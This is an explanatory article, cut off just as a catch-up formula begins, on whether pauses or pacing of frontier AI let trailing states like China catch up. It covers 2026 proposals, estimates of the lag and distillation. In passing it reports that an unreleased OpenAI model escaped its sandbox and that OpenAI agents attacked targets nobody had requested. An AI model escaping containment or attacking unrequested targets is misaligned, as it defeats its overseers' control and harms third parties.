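# Whether pauses on frontier AI let trailing states catch up, and whether that helps

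## What is a capability-threshold pause, and whom does it stop?

A capability-threshold pause is a halt on building artificial intelligence above a stated level of capability. Developers who have reached that level stop, while those below it may continue until they reach it. The best-known call for one came in March 2023, in an open letter asking the industry to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI. The industry did not stop. In 2026 the idea returned in a milder form, with proposals to slow the leading companies down. Both versions face the objection that whoever is behind, above all China, will use the time to catch up.

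The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers who build them. A developer makes such a system in a *training run*, a long computation that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well on its training data. Frontier runs need a great deal of *compute*, the computing capacity for training, studying and running AI systems. A *leading state* is one whose developers are at the frontier, today chiefly the United States, and a *trailing state* is one whose developers are behind it. The *lead* is the time between a leading developer reaching a capability and a trailing one reaching it, usually given in months.

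### The letter of March 2023

The argument began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The institute encouraged more research on making existing systems accurate, interpretable and robust, and did not want to halt AI in general.

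Hardly any developer could have broken such a rule. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter, and no other developer had shown the public a system as strong. Google had only just opened its chatbot Bard, which ran on a weaker model. A rival planning to train a system stronger than GPT-4 within the six months would have had to postpone it, but every other developer, in China or elsewhere, could have trained as before. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledged that the call addressed "a very small pool of actors", and answered the worry about other countries by saying that six months was too short for them to catch up.

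The same document shows how hard the threshold was to define. Asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the staff suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause might apply to all runs above some amount. Compute is easier to check than capability, but a fixed compute limit would not hold capability fixed. Training methods improve, so the same compute yields a stronger model each year, and a developer could eventually surpass GPT-4 while staying under the limit.

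None of the major laboratories paused, although the letter had gathered more than 30,000 signatures within six months (The Guardian, 2023). Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told the newspaper that he had not expected the companies to stop. He blamed a "race to the bottom" that their executives were locked into.

### Four arrangements that go by the name of a pause

Much of the disagreement over whether a pause helps trailing states comes from people having different kinds of pause in mind. For example, three developers in different states, A, B and C, might score 100, 85 and 60 on an agreed scale of capability. If the pause sets a capability limit, that limit is 100.

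| Arrangement | A, at 100 | B, at 85 | C, at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold pause that binds everyone | stays at 100 | may rise to 100, no further | may rise to 100, no further |
| Pause by A's state alone | stays at 100 | may rise to 100 and pass it | may rise to 100 and pass it |
| Mutual freeze | stays at 100 | stays at 85 | stays at 60 |
| Pacing | rises more slowly | rises, more slowly if the rule binds B | rises, more slowly if the rule binds C |

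The wording of the 2023 letter puts it in the first row, since the institute addressed all laboratories. In that row, A can lose at most its leads of 15 points over B and 40 over C, so it cannot fall behind on the scale while the rule holds. But a limit on training runs leaves B free to buy chips, hire researchers and improve its methods, so B may advance faster than A once the rule lapses.

The pause the letter called for could easily have become a one-state pause (the second row), because compliance was voluntary and a moratorium by the American government would have had no force in China. Some people want a one-state pause as a first step. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, by Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States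 is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced on, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

The third row is closer to what most advocates say they want. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most people who discuss a pause mean a mutual one, and even the campaign group PauseAI asks primarily for a treaty that China signs too. A mutual freeze prevents catching up because it holds the gap where it is, but this also invites the complaint that it protects the states already ahead. It is also awkward to write down, because instead of one limit for everybody it needs a separate limit for each party, at 100, 85 and 60, and some way of telling that B has not crept up to 88.

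Pacing is harder to classify because its effect on the gap depends on whom the rule binds. Suppose each developer gains a point a month when left alone, and a pacing rule halves that speed. If the rule binds only A, then after ten months A is at 105 and B is at 95, and the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 10. If it binds all three, A is at 105 and B is at 90. The gap is still 15 points, but A's lead in time has doubled, because B now needs thirty months to cover those points instead of fifteen.

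### Catching up and overtaking

If B reaches 100 while A is paused there, B *catches up* and A loses its advantage. If B goes past 100 while A must stay, B *overtakes* A and gains the advantage. A threshold that binds everyone allows B to catch up but not to overtake, so the objection that a pause would let China win the race applies only if China cheats or advances faster once the limit lifts. It also applies to a pause by the United States alone, if the pause lasts longer than China needs to close the gap.

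A separate objection applies even if B only catches up with A. A developer fifteen months ahead can spend some of those months on safety work and still be first, but a developer with no lead cannot. If B draws level, A loses that slack even though B never passes it. Pointing out that the limit binds everyone doesn't answer this objection, because B can still catch up.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The decision did not oblige OpenAI's rivals to wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the essay of that name, reports second-hand the view of Anthropic, a competitor, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. That is plausible among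 American companies because they are so close together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes them as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Whether it holds between states depends on how long the lead is and how fast a follower can close it.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

Most of the 2026 proposals avoid the word "pause". Leicht (2026) explains why in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing a speed, faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they cannot. He also concedes that no one knows how pacing would work in practice, and the proposals differ a good deal in what they would limit.

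The proposal with the most signatories sets no limit on AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems themselves. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the statement on 28 July and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the signatories' employers. The number of signatories has since reached 1,171. The employees wanted the option of gaining more time, and wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

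A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. Pacing in this sense does not restrict a trailing state if its AIs are below that level or if it is outside the jurisdiction. Lifland and colleagues expect American pacing to slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to distil (distillation trains one model on the outputs of another).

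In September, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and he could not see what developers would have done with the time. He changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI had begun to accelerate the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

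His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. This step would slow development, but only in the democracies. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

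By November he had an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build it first. Of his five principles, risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators deal mainly with finding out what a model can do, though he would also let the government block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The other two act on speed directly:

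- A waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a markedly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
- Capability thresholds that a company may pass only with matching safety and security, under the eye of a qualified agency. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that Amodei now prefers this to a cap on the compute that goes into capabilities research, a method he had also floated in September.

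Anthropic voluntarily took smaller steps. Lotz reports that it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

These measures would delay a leader by very different amounts. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept it up while AI research accelerated, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates come from one group's model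 and have wide margins of error. Still, the pretraining estimate suggests that a halt on large training runs that didn't restrict research might also delay a leader by less than the length of the halt, which affects how much a follower could gain from it.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) advocate the compute cap that Amodei passed over. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, an auditor would verify the figures, and the share going to capabilities research would then be capped. In the paper's worked example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by about a year.

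On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Progress past "successive capability thresholds" would require proof of sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026) quotes this passage in a piece of the same title, then dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Parekh points out that the proposal specifies no government role and no means of enforcement.

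The threshold pause has returned, now with a safety test for resuming. Under the 2023 letter, A would have stayed at 100 until a set date. Under Amodei's fifth principle, or OpenAI's version of it, A stays at 100 until it can show that 110 is safe, then faces another test at the next threshold. If the rule is American and B is Chinese, B faces no such test, so it gains on A during every pause and overtakes it if one lasts long enough.

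That leaves two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether and how quickly the gap between leading and trailing states closes when the leaders stop or slow down. The second is whether closing the gap makes restraint safer, fairer or easier to agree on.

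## How far behind are the trailing states, and has a slowdown ever closed the gap?

China is the nearest follower, and most broad tests put its best 2026 models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Other estimates range from under two months to nine, or give the gap as a percentage (3%). No leading state has ever deliberately halted AI development, so nobody has observed whether a follower would catch up during a real pause. The closest case is the year after GPT-4, when the best released models hardly improved.

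### The lag in months

The longest series of lag estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. To find the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long ago the best American model was last at that level, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. An American model led the index throughout that period.

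The American government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind. The method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

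p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated each model's score from its results in five equally weighted fields, including software engineering and cyber operations. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, about level with GPT-5, while GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

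By late May, Epoch AI had reported a shorter lag between closed models and *open-weight* ones, whose trained numbers anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap approximates the one between the two countries.

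The eight-point gap is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took more than eight months to cover. The lag could be as short as four months only because the frontier had moved unusually fast over the winter. A follower's lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in what its models can do grows.

The lag seems to have shortened on cyber tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found that recent Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed most like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months before it. The lag was somewhat longer on extended tasks.

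### Kimi K3 and the estimates of autumn 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and for a few days the gap seemed to have closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol respectively, at building the visible parts of websites. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

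In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that 24 of those 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps). None tested cyber, biology or long documents, and hardly any tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 did worse than an OpenAI model seven months older. Using the available results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. This falls between the scores of two OpenAI models released in February and March 2026, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same calculation on the index of Artificial Analysis, a model-testing platform, gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, but agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index.

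Other assessments were closer to the longer figure. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated the model significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks.

The newest estimates of China's AI gap with the US conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, measures the gap as a percentage of performance. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it was about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. It also quotes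 Stanford's AI Index, which found the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed".

A Mozilla report put China's open-weight AI models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published later, on 27 November, gave a lag of up to nine months. It linked the threat to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, among other pressures.

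| Measured by | Date (2026) | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, in China Daily | March | 2.7% | best model of each country |
| CAISI | April | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, public and non-public tests |
| Epoch AI | January to May | 4 months | ECI, open against closed models |
| UK AISI, in Clark | July | 4 to 7 months | cyber tests, open against closed models |
| scaling01 | July | 4.4 to 5.3 months | ECI, Kimi K3 |
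| scaling01 | July | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | 4 months | Chinese open models |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October | about 3% | best models of each country |
| Ahmed | November | up to 9 months | how far Chinese models may fall behind |

### Why the measures disagree

Percentages are the least informative of these figures, because they depend on where a scale has its zero. On the ECI, Fable 5 scores about 160 and Kimi K3 about 155.5. The difference is only 2.8%, but scaling01 calculated that it amounts to a lag of about five months. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4, from early 2023, is only 21% worse than Fable 5, although nobody would now use it for serious work. Percentages from different sources can also differ widely. Stanford put the gap at 2.7% in March, while Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about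 15% earlier in the year and still at 9% in May.

The estimated gap in months depends most on whether the tests are public or private. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

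*How far behind are open models?* (2026) measures how long after a closed model first passes a given score an open model does the same, across 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, probably because some developers train on the public questions or on questions very like them. From mid-2024 on, the results were much the same for Chinese open models alone.

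Private tests also have errors, which mostly exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI has had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, so its scores there may be too high. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's model on cloud computers itself and checking that it could reproduce one of the company's published scores. It also fixed its list of benchmarks in advance. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap deserves more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, even though CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer.

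All these lags also look backward, giving the age of the American model that China's best has just matched. If the leader stopped, its remaining lead would depend on how long China needed to match today's best American model. In July, scaling01 estimated this by extending the trend in Chinese ECI scores to the level of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic launched in April 2026. The trend reached that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Using only the steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai shortened the estimate to just under nine months. Sentinel, a forecasting team, gives a 73% chance that some Chinese model will reach an ECI of 160 by March 2027. These estimates suggest that the usual backward-looking figure understates how long a leader that stopped would stay ahead, at least if it stopped just after a large advance.

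Every published estimate of the lag compares released models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and counting from that day instead of its launch would add six weeks to the time China takes to match it. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks that American ones test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add about another month to their true lead. When a leader withholds a strong model, the gap between released models can close without any change in what the two countries are able to build.

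### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in compute than in capability. In November 2026, Epoch estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

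Two sites can't represent two whole countries, but the compute used to train individual Chinese and American models differs by a similar factor. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2025. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, nearly sixteen times as many, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Even Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Max run, at an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, used less compute than GPT-4 had two and a half years earlier.

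*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes China's deficit in computing power as "large and growing". Chinese developers are also short of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba, one of the biggest, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, and that start-ups have much less. China's domestic chips are also awkward to use. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that they often run on different software systems, so developers spend time adapting their models to each one.

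Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, largely credits efficiency for keeping Chinese labs less than a year behind with so little compute. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models. Anthropic also blames this practice, known as distillation, along with loopholes in the export controls. If the leader paused, a follower that relies on its own efficiency could keep advancing, while one that copies would have less and less to copy.

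### Europe, the Gulf, India and South Korea

A threshold pause would leave every other trailing state free to advance too, but in recent years none has been as close as China, except for a brief period when the French company Mistral was closer. In July 2024, its Mistral Large 2 scored 128.3 on Epoch AI's index, level with an OpenAI model released about two months earlier and nearly three points above the best Chinese model at the time. By May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9, a level that American models had reached the previous autumn, and the best Chinese models were more than four points above it. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

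The Gulf has fallen back further. In September 2023 the United Arab Emirates' Falcon-180B scored 111.1, almost the same as the best Chinese model that month. By May 2024 DeepSeek had matched GPT-4, while Falcon 2, a much smaller model released that month, scored 107.8.

The studies of the gap described here compare the United States with China, so they give no comparable lag for India or South Korea. Epoch's finding that every frontier model since 2023 has been American implies that both are behind, but not by how much. Mistral and Falcon were free to keep improving, yet within two years both were further from the frontier than China. Their record is a reason not to assume that any state below a threshold will reach it.

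### Was six months too short to catch up?

Epoch AI's scores can be used to check the Future of Life Institute's claim that other countries could not catch up in six months. A six-month pause starting on the date of its 2023 letter would have ended on 22 September 2023.

| Date | Best Chinese model on the index | ECI score | Points below GPT-4 | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2023 | Baichuan 2-13B | 100.2 | 25.6 | 6 |
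| Late September 2023 | Qwen-14B | 111.8 | 13.9 | 6 |
| November 2023 | Yi-34B | 117.3 | 8.5 | 8 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 125.5 | 0.2 | 14 |

The institute was right. At the end of the six months, the best Chinese model on the index was still well below GPT-3.5 Turbo (116.6), the weaker OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4. Chinese developers reached that level in November 2023 and matched GPT-4 in May 2024, about eight months after the six-month period ended. The early scores may understate what Chinese companies had, because most of the Chinese models on the index from 2023 are small ones that anyone could download. Companies may have had better private models, but those would have needed to be far better to change the conclusion.

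The lag on the day of the letter is harder to determine because the index has no Chinese model that old. Applying Epoch's rule to later models gives a lag of about eight months in November 2023, when the best Chinese model had only reached the level that American developers surpassed with GPT-4. The lag grew to 14 months by the following May, the longest in the series, even as the gap to GPT-4 shrank from 8.5 points to almost nothing. A follower's lag in months keeps growing until it reaches the level it is approaching, so that measure alone would have wrongly suggested that China was falling further behind.

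No company released a model that scored above GPT-4 on Epoch's index during the six months in question. The first scored model to pass it was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024, at 126.6. GPT-4 stood at 125.8, so the frontier had moved by less than a point in a year, and Epoch counts scores that close as equal. Epoch has no score for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and its much higher score for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from versions released later in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up to April 2024, when the best score began growing 90% faster.

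Only Anthropic, an American company, matched GPT-4 within that year. Mistral Large, the best French model in February 2024, scored five points below GPT-4. DeepSeek reached GPT-4's level two months after the year ended, using about a twentieth of its training compute.

The gap did close once, over 14 months in which the leaders' released models did not improve. But this was not a pause, because the American companies were training new models throughout. Within seven weeks of DeepSeek-V2, they had released GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the frontier to at least 130. A leader that had stopped training would have had no new model ready to release.

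A pause can cause a leader to fall behind after the pause has ended, which matters for judging the 2023 proposal. Suppose the proposed six-month pause had delayed every later American release by six months and left every Chinese release where it was. DeepSeek's R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with a score of 139.3. The best American model on that day would have been Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 132.3. China would have led by seven points and kept the lead for about five months, until the delayed release of OpenAI's o1.

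Both assumptions in this calculation favour China. Research can continue during a halt in training, so the American schedule would probably have slipped by less than six months. R1 was also a *reasoning model*, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had shown with o1-preview four months earlier that this approach worked. If OpenAI had been late, DeepSeek might have been late too. Still, the institute's answer left out that the real lag had fallen to about four months by early 2025, so a permanent six-month slip in the leader's schedule would more than erase its lead.

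### The delays of 2026

The delays that American companies have accepted are far smaller. Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its pretraining only on 30 November, so no measurement of the gap could reflect it yet. The effect may never be visible, because the AI Futures Project expects the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, while the shortest average lag that Epoch has reported is four months.

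Such a delay would be too short to show up in the index anyway. According to scaling01, OpenAI's scores have been rising by about 14 points a year and Anthropic's by about 25. At those rates, three days amounts to 0.1 to 0.2 points. Even if all of Anthropic's models arrived six weeks late, the loss would be about three points, less than the width of the margin of error around Kimi K3's score.

OpenAI's halt is a better candidate for a measurable effect because it covered all frontier training, but the estimates don't show that it narrowed the gap. Bloomberg Intelligence's gap fell from 6% in June to about 3% in October, after the halt became public in August. However, it had already fallen from 15% to 6% before August, while American companies were continuing at their usual pace, and the latest fall followed the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Models also take months to go from training to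 release, so a halt in the summer should show up mainly as weaker or later American releases towards the end of the year. The estimates in months don't show a narrowing either. Mozilla's estimate of four months in September matches Epoch's for the first part of the year, and according to the latest report, Ahmed's in November, China is in danger of falling further behind.

Several other things changed at the same time. The US government turned against distillation, and by September federal agencies had accused the six companies of it. Chinese developers became more efficient, and more of them reached the top group, so China no longer depended on DeepSeek for its best model. American companies also became slower to release their models. In July scaling01 suspected that they were holding back their strongest models because the law on releasing them was uncertain, and believed that the successors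 to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had already finished training. OpenAI also cancelled a release in 2026. A cancellation lowers the public American frontier just as a halt in training does, but it narrows the gap only on the leaderboards, because the company can still use the model in its own research.

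## How fast would a trailing state catch up if the leader stopped?

The usual estimate of how long China would take to catch up comes from one group, Lifland and colleagues. They put the American lead at four to eight months, but think China would need "approximately a year" to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because of *diffusion*, all the ways a leader's advances reach its followers. The more Chinese developers depend on diffusion, the more they would slow down as they approached a halted leader.

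### What would still reach a follower after a halt

A follower's own research would continue as before if the leader stopped. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that developers with about a tenth of their rivals' compute could move past the frontier only through original research. Copying mainly helps them draw level. Chinese developers do original work. According to thezvi, Moonshot says the new design of Kimi K3 makes it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into capability. But experiments use most of the compute that AI companies buy, and the largest advances of the past decade, including the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

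The United States can weaken this channel without a pause. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences before Chinese companies can rent large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to need a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

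Distillation would slowly become less useful to followers during a halt. A company that had stopped training would presumably still sell access to its best model, and a follower could train on that model's answers until its own was about as good. The simplest pause that Lifland and colleagues propose would even have companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Distillation also depends on what the leader has released, so a company that halted training but then released a stronger model it had held back would give followers something new to copy.

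Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used roughly four billion *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write) to pass on the skills of its R1 model to smaller "student" models. The result depends heavily on the size of the student. According to Epoch AI's figures, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model across many fields with several times less compute, though the reduction is probably less than tenfold.

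Followers could keep using published methods during a halt because nobody can withdraw them. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to it within seven months, scoring 80.3% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, although DeepMind had made public only a few high-level details of the design. Followers would eventually run short of known methods, but only if the halt also covered research. If it covered only large training runs, the leader's researchers would keep finding and publishing improvements, and a follower could use them to surpass the leader's existing model. The leader could also read the follower's papers and save the ideas for when it resumed training.

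Staff who move between the two countries also carry knowledge with them, and the United States is currently better at attracting them. After adjusting for the cost of living, Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. A long halt could weaken this advantage, since people who want to train frontier models might leave for places that still allowed it.

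A trailing state could also catch up immediately by stealing the *weights* of the leader's best model, which are the trained numbers that make it work. A halt means there is nothing newer to steal, but it also keeps the best model in the same data centres for months, which leaves more time to steal it. Lifland and colleagues think American companies are far from being able to keep a determined state out.

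### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

The American companies' evidence is mostly about the scale of distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's share could have been 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits to collect its models' answers.

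In a White House memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He also conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to determine what role distillation plays in each laboratory's work. That finding is badly needed because, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* acknowledges while favouring sanctions, the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any Chinese developer.

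In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5 but published no proof. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, too few to train such a model. The timing makes it unlikely that Moonshot built the whole model on Fable 5's answers, but it could still have used them in the last stages of training, and used older Claude models well before that. One tester whom thezvi quotes found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten.

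Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threatened sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign as a sign of American unease about China's progress. Some Western observers also doubt that distillation explains much. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi K3 owed much to Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources.

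The only numerical breakdown of Kimi K3's success is a guess by Gavin Leech, an independent researcher whom thezvi quotes. Leech attributed 15% of the model's outsized benchmark gains to distilling Claude, 25% to tuning for benchmarks, 20% to cheating on them, and 10% to innovations that Western companies did not already have. His estimate covers only one model's test results, so the 15% can't stand for the share of all Chinese progress that comes from America. It leaves out the American methods that Moonshot, like everyone else, had long been using.

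Efforts to stop distillation have provided better evidence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had shelved the blacklisting to avoid friction with Beijing, so stopping distillation was left mostly to the companies. In October Anthropic announced new defences. One prevents customers from editing the conversation around a record of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic describes such editing as a common technique for illicit distillation. Others detect bulk extraction and make it more expensive. Anthropic says these measures reduced the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99% (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

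The following month the Chinese company Z.AI missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' anonymous sources attributed the delay partly to more effective safeguards against distillation, and thought the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size. So the safeguards seem to have slowed Z.AI, but its own research kept it progressing. A few weeks at one company is too little evidence to estimate what share of its progress had depended on distillation.

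### Gan's formula for the catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, turns the argument about diffusion into a formula. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap *G* each month, so its speed is *a* + δ*G*. The catch-up time then follows in four steps:

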